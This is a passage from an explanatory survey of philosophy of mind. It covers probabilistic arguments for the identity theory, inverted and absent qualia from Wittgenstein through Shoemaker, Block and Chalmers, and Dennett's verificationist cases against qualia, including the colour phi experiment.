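An identity theorist may object that the dualist has added the law to fit the results. As Huemer points out, making a theory more specific to fit the data makes the data more probable on the theory but lowers the theory's prior probability. Suppose a dualist had thought, before the nine occasions, that a strict law and an open chance were equally likely. Then the nine matches had a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10 = 0.55 on D, and the odds on identity rise from 4:1 to about 7:1. Further matches add little, because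 all the matches together can never more than double the original odds. That limit is 1 divided by the probability that the dualist gave to a strict law in advance. So how much the matches favour identity depends mainly on how surprising strict laws would be if dualism were true.

The result also depends on whether the pains have effects. If they do, a missing pain would change what the person says, so anyone could count the matches, and the 10 to 1 ratio stands. But on epiphenomenalism, the brain produces both the report and the memory, so a person whose brain state occurred without the pain would still say "it hurts" and later remember that it hurt. Both hypotheses therefore predict the eight remembered matches, and only the pain the person is feeling now can count as evidence. That one match has a probability of ½ on D with an open chance, so it favours I by only 2 to 1.

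Huemer argues that no evidence of this kind favours physicalism in general. Dualists can adjust their laws to fit whatever correlations turn up, but physicalists can also adjust which physical or functional states they match with which sensations. Functionalists, for example, allow that a state which plays the role of pain in one brain may play a different role in another. Like dualists who leave the chance of a match open, they therefore leave open how often the state and the pain will match across people, and nine matches in nine people would count against them too. The matches support the specific claim that this kind of pain is this kind of brain state.

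Model selection gives a similar result. Under the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's rule, a model's score is the logarithm of the highest probability it can give the data, minus its number of free settings. The identity theory and the dualism with an open chance can both give the nine matches a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The dualism has one free setting, p, so the identity theory scores one point higher. This penalty is only approximate, because the best value of p lies at the edge of its range. A dualism with a strict law has no free setting, so it scores the same as the identity theory. A better score is a reason to expect better predictions from a model, which is different from a reason to think the model is true.

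### Where the starting odds come from

If the observations are neutral, Smart's case depends on giving dualism a lower probability at the start. Huemer argues that simplicity gives no reason to do this. When the French astronomer Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he could have proposed two, three, or eighty-three. There is no largest number, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink as the number of planets grows. This reasoning doesn't apply to physicalism and dualism, which are two of about four answers to the question of how mental and physical states are related, along with idealism, which reduces the physical to the mental, and neutral monism, which reduces both to something else. Huemer notes that by 1984 Smart had changed his mind about appealing to simplicity.

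Gosse's case is easier to handle this way. His hypothesis makes the fossils certain only because he wrote them into it. A world could have begun in 4000 BC in enormously many ways, and hardly any of them include pterodactyl bones in the right strata, so the version that fits has a tiny prior probability. A dualist who proposes a strict law for one kind of pain is choosing among far fewer possibilities. The comparison with Gosse is fairer if dualism needs separate laws for every shade of colour and every kind of ache. Chalmers has suggested that it doesn't, because the basic laws could connect fundamental physical things with very simple ingredients of experience. Such laws would not have the oddity Smart complained of.

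Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin defended the identity theory by a different argument, closer to Place's than to Smart's. They argued that each kind of sensation is correlated with a kind of brain state, and that we should believe the two are identical because identity best explains the correlation. Jaegwon Kim, in *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don't Work* (2005), objected that identities do not explain correlations. A correlation requires two things, as Smart had noted in 1959 when he wrote that we can correlate footprints with burglars but not Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. If the pain is the brain state, then "the pain occurs whenever the state does" means only "the state occurs whenever it does", and there is nothing to explain. A 2013 article, *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, presents this as a dilemma in which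 either the correlations are trivial or the identities are brute facts, like the dualist's laws.

Identity theorists have a reasonable answer to the triviality objection. People detect pain by feeling it and detect the brain state with a scanner, and it isn't trivial that the two methods always agree. Their detecting the same thing would explain the agreement. Identity theorists can also deny that an identity is brute in the way a law is. Once astronomers know that the Evening Star is the Morning Star, they have no further need to explain what keeps the two together, whereas it always makes sense to ask why a law linking two different things holds. If they are right, the dualist does have more unexplained facts than the identity theorist, as Smart originally claimed.

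The correlations may not be the kind the argument requires. Brandon Towl discusses the hypothalamus, whose activity correlates with feelings of thirst. He would assume that this activity causes changes in other, conscious parts of the brain, not that it is the thirst. A loose correlation like this gives no reason to infer identity. If the argument requires a perfect correlation, he thinks there are too few known cases to support a generalisation about all sensations.

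William Lycan, an American materialist, concedes more. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, he finds the standard objections to dualism unconvincing and admits that he does not proportion his belief to the evidence. In a passage that Pollack (2008) quotes, he accepts that parsimony is a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another but calls it "a very posterior reason", because it only matters when nearly everything else is equal. Dualists don't think everything else is equal, because they think sensations have features that brain states lack.

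Mandik and Weisberg, in *Type-Q Materialism*, argue from Quine's work that parsimony deserves more weight than this. We believe in physical objects because they help explain the course of our experience. Chalmers himself relies on such reasoning when he rejects the hypothesis that his experiences are random and uncaused. Mandik and Weisberg think the same standard counts against adding non-physical qualia, since Quine thought the stimulation of nerve endings already explains what people wanted qualia to explain. This is a strong point against epiphenomenal qualia in particular, because they cause nothing and so explain nobody's behaviour. But a dualist will answer that we notice pains, rather than introducing them as a hypothesis to explain something else. To meet that answer, a physicalist has to show that what we notice in a pain could be physical. Smart tried to show this with his topic-neutral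 account, though he trusted it less than any of his other replies.

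## 1969 to 1995: whether swapped or missing experience could go undetected

Schlick dismissed the idea of swapped colours because nobody can compare one person's green with another's. From the late 1960s, philosophers used cases like Ann's overnight swap to argue that the idea makes sense. They started from a story in lecture notes that Wittgenstein wrote in the 1930s, which were published in 1968.

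In Wittgenstein's story, a man says that today he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red, and that the glowing coal looks cold and the clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to say that the man saw red what we saw blue. We would know what he meant by "red" and "blue" because he had always used the words as we do. In *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, Stern thinks this was probably the first discussion of a swap inside one person. The man notices the swap himself, and others can learn of it from what he says.

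### How a swap in one person would show

Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, pointed out that evidence of a swap can be nonverbal. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for food when it sees red. One day it starts pressing the lever for green instead, and seems surprised when no food arrives. Its trainer has some evidence that its experiences of red and green have swapped.

When a person reports a swap, a sceptic may suspect that only their grasp of colour words has changed. Shoemaker answered with an imagined man called George, whose colours change in three stages. The spectrum is shown as a vertical strip divided into six equal bands, A to F from top to bottom. George starts with normal colour vision, then says the strip looks as if somebody had exchanged A and F and turned each of them upside down. The bottom of A now looks to him the way the top of F used to look.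 So he easily tells apart shades on either side of the line between A and B, which other people find hard, and has trouble telling the bottom of A from the bottom of E, which other people find easy. Later he reports the same change for B and E, and later still for C and D. Each time, the way he sorts colours supports his report.

After the third exchange George again agrees with everyone else about which colours are alike, but he says that every colour looks the way its opposite used to look. Someone who first met him then could find nothing odd in how he sorts colours. An examiner who had tested him throughout would have evidence for each change, and the three changes add up to a complete swap. Shoemaker granted that human colour experience may not be symmetrical enough for this to work, but he thought it enough that some colour experience could allow it, such as vision in black, white and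 grey.

### From one person to two

In 1982 Shoemaker argued that anyone who accepts Wittgenstein's story should also accept that colour experience could be swapped between people. As Stern reports the argument, if Fred's colours swap at noon and nobody else's do, Fred's experience differs from other people's either before noon or after it. If it can differ for an afternoon, it is hard to see why it could not differ for a lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Shoemaker credited the point to a 1966 work by Taylor. Later in the notes that contain his story, Wittgenstein had already asked why, if this can happen at all, it should not always be the case, and called this "a very serious situation".

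In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne sets out the argument in four steps, each meant to make the next one plausible:

1. Ann's colours swap overnight. She notices, and other people can tell from what she says and does.
2. Ann learns to call grass "green" again, but she remembers that it used to look different. She can still tell people about the swap.
3. Ann loses her memory of how things used to look. She now behaves as she would have if she had only lost her memory. She can't detect the swap, but people who knew her at the time may remember it.
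4. Somebody has had swapped colours since birth. Neither that person nor anyone who observes their behaviour has any sign of it.

Block's *Wittgenstein and Qualia* gives a more concrete version, in which a surgeon might cause the swap by crossing wires in the visual system of an eighteen-year-old. By 60, the patient has adapted to ordinary colour words and forgotten everything from before the age of 50.

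The crossed wires suggest a test that Schlick did not consider. Suppose many adults have this operation and all report that their colours have swapped. Surgeons would then have evidence that this kind of crossing swaps colours. If they found the same crossing in someone who was born with it, they would have some reason to think that person's colours were swapped too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a brain that grows up with crossed wires might adjust to them. But it would favour one hypothesis over the other, contrary to the claim, made in the argument against swapped colours, that no observation could. A physicalist can accept this swap, as they can the one in Locke's story.

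There are several ways to resist the four steps. Dennett's doubt about Ann's memory applies at step 2, and he also asked whether adapting to the swap might undo it. Shoemaker's later chapter *Intrasubjective/intersubjective* considers the objection that someone who wakes with swapped colours merely misperceives the colours of things. That seems to fit step 1, where Ann may well believe briefly that the grass has turned red. It fits step 2 less well, because by then she correctly judges that the grass is green but still says it looks different.

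Stern and John Canfield object that the first step makes sense only because the man in Wittgenstein's story has used colour words normally all his life and suddenly reports a change. Neither is true of the person at step 4. Stern compares the argument to reasoning that because our senses sometimes mislead us, they might always do so.

He also translates a passage from 1937 in which Wittgenstein imagines that everyone carries a board of colour samples from birth. A child writes each colour word beside a sample, where nobody else can see it, and consults the board before using the word. Wittgenstein then supposes we discover that a man who uses colour words perfectly has written "red" beside the green sample. He asks why we should conclude that the man meant green all along, when we could just as well call the board irrelevant to what the man meant.

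The board story is a good reason to deny that swapped colours would change what the word "red" means, but a weaker reason to deny any difference between the two people, since their boards do differ. Someone who accepts step 2 must also explain how the difference could disappear at step 3, where the only change is that Ann forgets. A strict verificationist might say that it does disappear, or that it lasts only as long as somebody's diary records it. Someone who holds the Frege–Schlick view can accept step 3 and reject step 4.

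Shoemaker suggested another test, which would apply even to people whose colour experiences have differed since birth. If two people could merge into one person who remembered the experiences of both, that person could compare how tomatoes had looked to each of them and tell everyone else the result. Schlick had objected to joining two nervous systems because the comparison would take place in a single consciousness. That objection doesn't rule out Shoemaker's test so easily, because the merged person would be remembering experiences the two had while separate. The test does require that the memories survive the merger unchanged. Shoemaker left open whether such a merger is possible.

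### Block and Fodor against functionalism

To refute functionalism, a swap has to leave unchanged everything that a person's inner states cause, not only their behaviour. Block illustrated the kind of organisation he had in mind with a simple machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
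| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

*What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) criticised the theory that each type of mental state is a state in a table describing how a person works. In a table for a coin-operated machine, state 2 is whatever state makes the machine respond to coins in a particular way, whether it contains gears or transistors. A table for a person would be vastly more complicated, and its steps might be matters of chance.

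Most of Block and Fodor's objections concerned the details of machine tables. For example, a machine described by such a table is in one state at a time, but a person can think and feel at once. But their objection from qualia threatened functionalism in general. They found it reasonable to say that nothing is a pain unless it feels like one, however it is connected to other states. If two people's states could have the same connections but feel different, those connections would not determine how a state feels.

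Block and Fodor thought a functionalist could answer in two ways. Perhaps the laws of nature prevent functionally identical states from feeling different. Or perhaps the difference doesn't matter, because if we learned that everyone's pains felt slightly different, we might reasonably go on calling them all pains. But if the feeling doesn't matter, a state that plays the role of pain but has no feeling at all also counts as pain. They called this "totally unacceptable".

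Their argument depends on such cases being possible, and their main support for this was that they found the usual verificationist objections unpersuasive. Byrne thinks this doesn't show that a swap is possible. We can learn only by investigation that gold has the atomic number 79, but it doesn't follow that gold could have had a different one.

Shoemaker accepted that swaps are possible and tried to reconcile functionalism with them. He thought that to see something as blue, a person must be in whatever qualitative state blue things normally produce in that person at that time, and that this state may differ between people. He gave up on defining any particular quale by its causes and effects, but thought functionalists could still define similarity between qualia. Two experiences are alike if, when one person has both, they tend to make that person believe the things seen are alike. This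 defence works only if every state with the right causes and effects has some feeling, so Shoemaker also had to rule out absent qualia.

### Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia

Shoemaker's argument runs as follows.

1. Being in pain tends to make people groan and believe that something is wrong with their bodies. It also tends to make them believe that they feel a certain way.
2. Suppose that a state with no feeling could be functionally identical to pain. It would have all of these effects, including the belief that one feels a certain way.
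3. Then whether a state had a feeling would make no difference to what it caused.
4. Nobody can know about a feature of a state that makes no difference to what the state causes.
5. So nobody could know that they had feelings, even by introspection.
6. But people do know that they have feelings.
7. So no state without a feeling is functionally identical to pain.

Shoemaker considered whether a brain scanner might detect a missing feeling. A man might groan and sincerely complain of pain while a scanner doesn't find the brain state that goes with our own pains. Shoemaker asked how we know that our own brain state comes with a feeling. If our behaviour and introspection are enough to show it, then so are the man's, and the scanner has shown only that his pain has a different physical basis.

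Shoemaker wrote that this "is not a 'verificationist' argument", and as he stated it he was right, because he did not assume that an unverifiable claim is meaningless. Step 4 comes from a causal theory of knowledge, according to which we know only about things that affect us. Step 6 reflects his view that when people say how they feel, they are talking about something they can know. Someone could accept both steps and still think many untestable claims are true.

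### Block's reply

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, rejected step 3 but did not dispute the causal theory of knowledge or the claim that we know how our pains feel. He asked readers to imagine a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head with a little man in it. Signals from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps. An enormous table on the wall describes you as the small one describes the Coke machine. The man's blackboard reads "1,975". He looks at the lamps, finds the matching box in the table, replaces the number with "7,651" and presses the buttons the table prescribes. The body then behaves exactly as you would.

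When you have a headache and ask for aspirin, the body asks for aspirin too. The little man needn't have a headache, and Block saw no obvious reason to think that the body has one either. He called a state that plays the same role as pain but doesn't feel like anything "ersatz pain". He wanted only to show that people who think ersatz pain is possible need not accept step 3. He did not expect the story to convince anyone else, because he thought intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.

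Block compared feelings to the fluid in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without any fluid, but it doesn't follow that the fluid does nothing in the hydraulic one. Similarly, your pain's feeling may be what makes you groan, even if lamps and buttons make the other body groan. Block thought that Shoemaker had confused two claims:

- *Your* pain could lack its feeling and still have all the same effects.
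- *Some other* state, with no feeling, could have the effects that your pain has.

If the first claim were true, feelings would have no more effect than the colour of the wires in a sealed computer, and Block granted that nobody could know about them. But the possibility of absent qualia implies only the second claim. Shoemaker could reinterpret step 4 to rule out knowledge under the second claim too, but Block thought that this would beg the question. The reinterpreted step would also imply that nobody could know there was fluid in the hydraulic computer.

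Shoemaker defended his conclusion in a reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. Block's answer seems to defeat the argument as Shoemaker first stated it. One worry remains, because the body with the little man inside also insists that it knows it is in pain. If knowing that you feel something requires being able to rule out that you are such a body, then nobody knows that they feel anything. But this requirement is much stronger than what the causal theory requires, and it resembles the demand for a test. If Shoemaker's argument included this requirement, it would rely on the evidential version of the testability premise, applied to what people know about themselves, but not on the meaning version.

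Someone who opened the head would find the little man, but people disagree about whether this would be evidence that the body feels nothing. *The China Brain*, which presents Block's case against such systems, answers the objection that a lump of grey matter is no more likely to have qualia than a crowd of little men. It replies that we have both brains and qualia, so we know that brains can have qualia, but we know nothing comparable about little men.

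### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers thought that appeals to intuition had produced a stand-off. A functional duplicate of a brain, in his sense, is a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as the brain's parts, in enough detail to determine how it would behave in any situation. He allowed that such a duplicate without experience is conceivable, and perhaps logically possible, but asked whether the laws of nature permit one.

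Suppose a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons is a functional duplicate of you but feels nothing. Surgeons could turn you into such a robot by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. At the start you are enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game, and at the end there is no experience at all. Somewhere in between, your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

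If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of it. Chalmers thought this very unlikely, because no other basic law of nature has jumps of that kind. If experience faded, the uniforms would look a tepid pink to someone halfway along, whom Chalmers called Joe. Joe would still exclaim about the bright red, because his organisation is the same as yours. He would be rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, which Chalmers found very hard to believe. The simplest way to avoid this result is to suppose that experience doesn't fade, in which case the robot has experience too.

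The American philosopher John Searle had suggested that the patient might know what was happening. The patient might want to cry out that he is going blind, but hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's head could produce the new belief that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and Searle would not want to attribute the belief to the chips.

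Critics also point to people who are blind but deny it, and so seem badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replied that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. That is a fair distinction, but his argument still needs a reason to trust Joe's reports. Someone who doubts that chips can support experience already thinks the robot speaks falsely when it reports experiencing bright red uniforms. Since chips produce some of what Joe says, that person has little reason to expect his reports to be accurate. Chalmers answered that the robot's case differs because there is nobody in it to be wrong.

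### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out swaps. If your experience of red gradually became an experience of blue as the chips went in, you could still feel as intensely as you claimed at every stage and notice every distinction you reported. Chalmers used a second argument against swaps.

Suppose you see red where your silicon duplicate sees blue. Surgeons replace your brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one of the ten steps must change the colour noticeably. The surgeons build the silicon circuit for that step, install it beside the neurons it would replace, and connect both to a switch. When they flip the switch, the apple on your desk goes from red to blue, or at least to a noticeably different colour. When they flip it back, the apple turns red again.

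You notice nothing, because the two circuits do the same job and your organisation is the same whichever one is working. You don't react, and on any view that ties judgements to what happens in the brain, you don't even think that something has changed. Chalmers thought it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention could fail to notice their colour experiences switching back and forth. The same argument works against absent qualia, with vivid and dull experiences in place of red and blue.

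Chalmers admitted that the switch cannot test whether experience depends on how fast a system runs or on its history. He also allowed that two functional duplicates might differ by a shade too slight to notice, or only at the edges of vision where neither is attending. He thought these possibilities were arbitrary and not worth defending.

### Why natural law and not logic

Chalmers concluded that, by a law of nature, functional duplicates have the same experiences. He gave two reasons for not treating this as a logical necessity. First, fading and dancing qualia are intelligible, though unlikely. Second, the argument starts from the fact that some brains have experiences and extends this to their duplicates, but logic alone does not guarantee that any brain has experiences. A functional duplicate without experience, or even a zombie (a physical duplicate without experience), might therefore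 be logically possible. The conclusion is compatible with some forms of physicalism and with a dualism in which a basic law connects organisation to experience.

The law may also apply to fewer things than the story suggests. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that the law could be true even if every conscious system is made of cells like ours, since the laws of nature might prevent other materials from reproducing the organisation that consciousness requires.

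### Could experience change without anyone noticing?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that undetected dancing qualia would be absurd. He sees nothing strange in introspection missing a real change in experience if the circuit at the back of the brain sends exactly the same signals forward after the switch. *Hidden Qualia* adds a reason to be wary of assuming that introspection would catch such a change. We learned what qualia are from examples we could attend to and remember, so we would think of them as open to introspection even if some were not.

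Chalmers pointed out that in ordinary life, conscious people who are rational and attentive can generally judge their experiences accurately. When experience fades as someone falls asleep, the way their brain works changes too. So ordinary cases don't test his principle, since none of them is known to involve a change in experience while organisation stays the same.

Chalmers suggested that someone might one day perform the experiment on him, and predicted that he would report a constant red throughout. He thought the evidence would then be hard to dispute seriously. But by his own argument he would give that report whether or not his colours danced, because the report depends only on his organisation. The report therefore gives an observer no evidence either way, and his own memory of a constant red gives him none. The surgeons can see which circuit is working, but not whether the colour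 has changed. The result would count against dancing only for someone who already believed that such a change would be noticed.

Chalmers's best defence of the belief that we would notice changes in our experience is what follows from giving it up. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its organisation stays the same. If experience depended on such details, our experience of colour might be changing all the time, and we could not object that we would have noticed. A physicalist who thinks that experience depends on neurons in particular can reply that a neuron is still a neuron after a few of its molecules are replaced, whereas a chip is a different kind of thing. Chalmers saw no principled reason to draw the line there. An identity theorist has one if pain is a specific biological process, but must then accept that switching from neurons to a chip could change or remove an experience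 without the person being able to tell.

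## 1988 to 1993: Dennett's verification argument against qualia

Chalmers found it hard to believe that someone's colours could switch back and forth without their noticing. Seven years earlier, in "Quining Qualia", Dennett had argued that people can't tell, even in their own case, whether their qualia have changed, and he took this as a reason to deny that qualia exist. The verb in his title comes from a satirical dictionary of philosophers' names, where it means to deny resolutely that something exists or matters.

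Dennett accepted that people have experiences and that experiences have properties. He denied that any of these properties are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known, as the tradition says qualia are. He thought the mistake starts with innocent remarks, such as that orange juice tastes different after a mouthful of pancake and maple syrup. People then suppose that they could strip away everything else, including what reached the tongue and how the drinker reacted, and be left with the taste itself. Dennett thought that nothing would be left. Because he was attacking an intuition rather than a definition, he used fifteen cases, which he called "intuition pumps", instead of a formal proof.

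### The Brainstorm machine and the two operations

In one of Dennett's cases, a machine like the one in the film *Brainstorm* feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. Suppose Ann shuts her eyes and the machine connects her to Ben. She describes everything he is looking at correctly, except that she reports a yellow sky and red grass, which seems to show that their colour experiences differ. Then a technician turns the plug 180 degrees and reinserts it, and Ann reports a blue sky and green grass. Dennett pointed out that to decide which orientation is right, the builders would have to calibrate the machine by making Ann's and Ben's reports agree, and their reports agreed before anyone built it. He concluded that nobody could compare two people's qualia "even with perfect technology".

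This conclusion is too strong. The case shows that reports can't settle which way the plug should go, but the builders might have other grounds. If they could match each nerve cell in Ben's visual system with its anatomical counterpart in Ann's, they would have a reason to connect the counterparts. This assumes that similar nervous systems produce similar experiences. A sceptic will reject that, but then the doubt is about the assumption rather than the plug.

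Ann's overnight swap seemed to avoid the problem, because a single person has both experiences. Dennett replied that a surgeon could produce Ann's surprise in two ways:

- The surgeon reverses the signals in an early pathway, such as the optic nerve. By hypothesis, this swaps her qualia.
- The surgeon leaves that pathway alone and reverses the links to memory through which her brain compares today's colours with yesterday's. By hypothesis, this leaves her qualia as they were and changes only how she reacts to them.

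After either operation, Ann wakes up and says the grass has turned red. Nothing in her experience favours one explanation over the other. Her memory connects today's experience with yesterday's much as the cable connects her experience with Ben's, and either connection could invert the colours.

The case shows that Ann can't tell by introspection alone which operation she had, but she could still find out by asking the surgeon. Dennett used two further cases to argue that outside evidence can also fail to settle such questions.

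### Chase and Sanborn

Chase and Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the flavour constant. Both loved the coffee when they joined about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his tasting machinery, so he no longer gets the taste he loved.

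Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standard of comparison may have changed, like that of an adult who finds the desks in an old classroom smaller than he remembers. Or the taste and the standards may both have changed somewhat for each man.

Dennett thought that tests could help with the extreme possibilities. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes ago, we should doubt his claim about how coffee tasted six years ago. If he does very well in blind tastings and knows a lot about styles of coffee, that supports his story of growing sophistication. A physiologist might find a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds, which would support Sanborn's story. But a taster's behaviour always reflects both how the coffee tastes and how he reacts to the taste. If the taste has shifted a little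 and Chase's standards have shifted slightly less than he thinks, no test of this sort will separate the two changes.

Chase's own opinion doesn't separate the two factors either, since it is also a product of both. Dennett compared him to someone wondering whether they have a fever or only feel feverish. Chase can be confident that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't, but his account of what changed is a guess until he tests himself as others might test him.

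It is also unclear what Chase means by "that taste". His wife tells him that disliking the coffee changes the experience, and he comes to agree. An experienced beer drinker might similarly say that nobody could like the flavour of a first sip, and that the flavour they enjoy now is a different one. If so, the taste depends partly on the drinker's response and isn't intrinsic. If Chase insists that the taste is the same and only his liking for it has changed, he has to separate the taste from every reaction to it, including his recognising it. Dennett thought that most people have never settled which of these they mean. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone can test. If "the same taste" has two meanings, there may be no single answer to whether Chase's coffee tastes the same until we say which one is meant.

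Dennett found the same problem in reports of brain damage. One patient saw colours normally to the right of centre but only greys to the left, and said so. Another could not name the colours he saw or pick out a colour when he heard its name, yet he sorted colours without error and was unaware that anything was wrong. We could judge whether the second man's qualia were intact by his sorting, his naming or his lack of complaint. These usually agree, and Dennett thought that our ordinary idea of qualia doesn't tell us which to follow when they conflict.

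### Recovery after surgery

Suppose surgeons cross Chase's taste connections so that sugar tastes salty to him and salt tastes sour. In time he adapts so completely that he behaves and talks as he did before the operation. Suppose too that physiologists work out how he did it, and trace the change to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Dennett argued that two stories would still fit:

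- Sugar still produces the wrong taste, but Chase's memory of how things used to taste has changed to match, so he notices nothing odd.
- The comparison with memory happens just before the taste arises, and corrects it, so that sugar tastes sweet to him again.

The taste is an input to the comparison if Chase's memory has changed, and its output if the taste is back to normal. The physiologists can't tell which it is, even from a complete description of the comparison. Chase can't tell either, because he would feel that all was well in both cases. The physiologists could decide to use "qualia" for some property they can detect, but Chase might complain that this isn't what he means by the word.

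This led Dennett to a dilemma for believers in qualia:

1. Either some possible evidence would show whether a person's qualia have changed, or none would.
2. If some would, it consists of behavioural and physiological tests that outsiders can carry out as well as the person can, and usually better. Then we know about our qualia in the way that we know the temperature of a room.
3. If none would, the person can't know whether their qualia have changed.
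4. In neither case does the person know it directly.

Believers in qualia want facts about qualia to be solid enough to challenge physicalism, and they also want each person to have special knowledge of their own qualia. Dennett thought they couldn't have both, because anyone who lets evidence confirm a claim about their qualia must also let evidence refute it.

Physicalists such as Place and Smart could accept step 2. Place already held that people can be wrong about their sensations, and Smart expected physiology to gain authority over what people say. The dilemma is a problem for people who define qualia as things their owners know directly and who think this knowledge covers changes over years. It is less of a problem for someone who claims only to know how the coffee tastes now. Dennett considered the reply "I know how it is with me right now" and asked what point there was in asserting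 it if nothing followed about whether the speaker was in Chase's position or Sanborn's. But if Chase knows that the coffee tastes of anything at all, it follows that he knows he isn't a zombie.

Dennett accepted a modest kind of privacy. He described an old spies' trick, made famous by Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, in which two agents each carry half of a torn Jello box. The torn edge is so complicated that the easiest way to describe the shape that fits it is to point to the edge. Dennett thought that our senses pick out properties in a similar way. Someone who hears an osprey for the first time learns more about its sound than a bird book could have told them, because their hearing is sensitive to far more detail than the book's words convey. Ann's senses may respond to slightly different properties from Ben's, and Dennett allowed them no privacy beyond this. On his view, asking whether Ann's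 blue is Ben's blue amounts to asking whether they would tell colours apart in the same way under many conditions, and experimenters can find that out. A physicalist can easily accept this kind of privacy, but it rules out a swap of colour experiences that could never be detected.

### The spot that changes colour

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett applied similar reasoning to events that last a fraction of a second. In a 1992 journal article, he and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne discussed a "colour phi" experiment that Kolers and von Grünau had published in 1976.

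When two small spots up to about four degrees apart flash one after the other, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had asked Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. In the experiment, a red spot came on, and 200 milliseconds later a green spot came on somewhere else. People reported that the spot started to move and then changed abruptly from red to green partway across, and they used a pointer to mark where it changed. But their brains could not have registered any green until the green spot appeared, at the end of the apparent movement, which raises the question of how they could see the spot turn green on the way.

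Dennett and Kinsbourne described two explanations.

- On the *Stalinesque* account, which they named after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the experience until the green spot has registered and inserts the movement and the change of colour. The person then experiences the edited version and remembers it accurately.
- On the *Orwellian* account, which they named after George Orwell's Ministry of Truth, the person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one. The brain at once replaces the memory of this with a false memory of a moving spot.

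One way to test for the Stalinesque delay is to ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected people to press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed. People's deliberate responses come almost as fast as their nerves allow, which leaves little time for a delay of 200 milliseconds. That seems to favour the Orwellian account. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the brain started the button press before the person was conscious of the red spot.

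Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist, and Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, had already argued in much this way about touch. Libet held that the brain needs up to about 500 milliseconds of activity to produce a conscious sensation. Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt a touch like the ones Libet had used. They took 358 milliseconds on average. Allowing for the time it takes to speak, she concluded that they must have felt the touch within about 200 milliseconds. Libet replied that a person can begin saying a word unconsciously.

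The person in the colour experiment can't tell us which account is right, because on both accounts they will sincerely say they saw a spot move and change colour. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the accounts agreed about every event in the brain and disagreed only about which events to call conscious. They called this "a difference that makes no difference", which is very close to James's version of the pragmatist maxim.

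Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted that some untestable differences are real. They pointed out that if a dictatorship altered all the newspapers, videotapes and gravestones, we might be unable to tell whether it had staged a trial or invented one afterwards, but they still counted these as two different histories. They argued that the case of the spot is different because a trial takes place in a courtroom and nothing in the brain corresponds to one. People tend to imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, which Dennett and Kinsbourne called the Cartesian Theater. In their "Multiple Drafts" model, different parts of the brain register position, colour and motion at different times, and revise the results as they go. No single moment counts as the one when the results become conscious. If so, there is no answer to whether the brain made its revision before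 or after that moment.

Several critics called this verificationism. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, replied that they were realists about conscious experiences, in the way that one can be a realist about the British Empire. The Empire signed a truce with the United States on 24 December 1814, but its troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 because they had not heard about it. We can say when each official learned of the truce, but there is no exact moment at which the Empire learned of it, because the Empire was nothing over and above its officials and institutions. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the same of a person and the processes in that person's brain.

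This reply depends on how blurred the start of an experience is, not on the meaning version of the testability premise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the brain registers red 100 milliseconds after the red flash and green 300 milliseconds after it. If the person becomes conscious of the stationary red spot before the 300-millisecond mark, the Orwellian account is right. If the person isn't conscious of anything until later, the Stalinesque account is right. If the start of the experience were blurred by 50 milliseconds around the 150-millisecond mark, the Orwellian account would still be clearly right. The question has no answer only if we could equally well put the start on either side of the 300-millisecond mark. Dennett and Kinsbourne did think that the blur could last several hundred milliseconds, but that is a claim about the brain that evidence could overturn.

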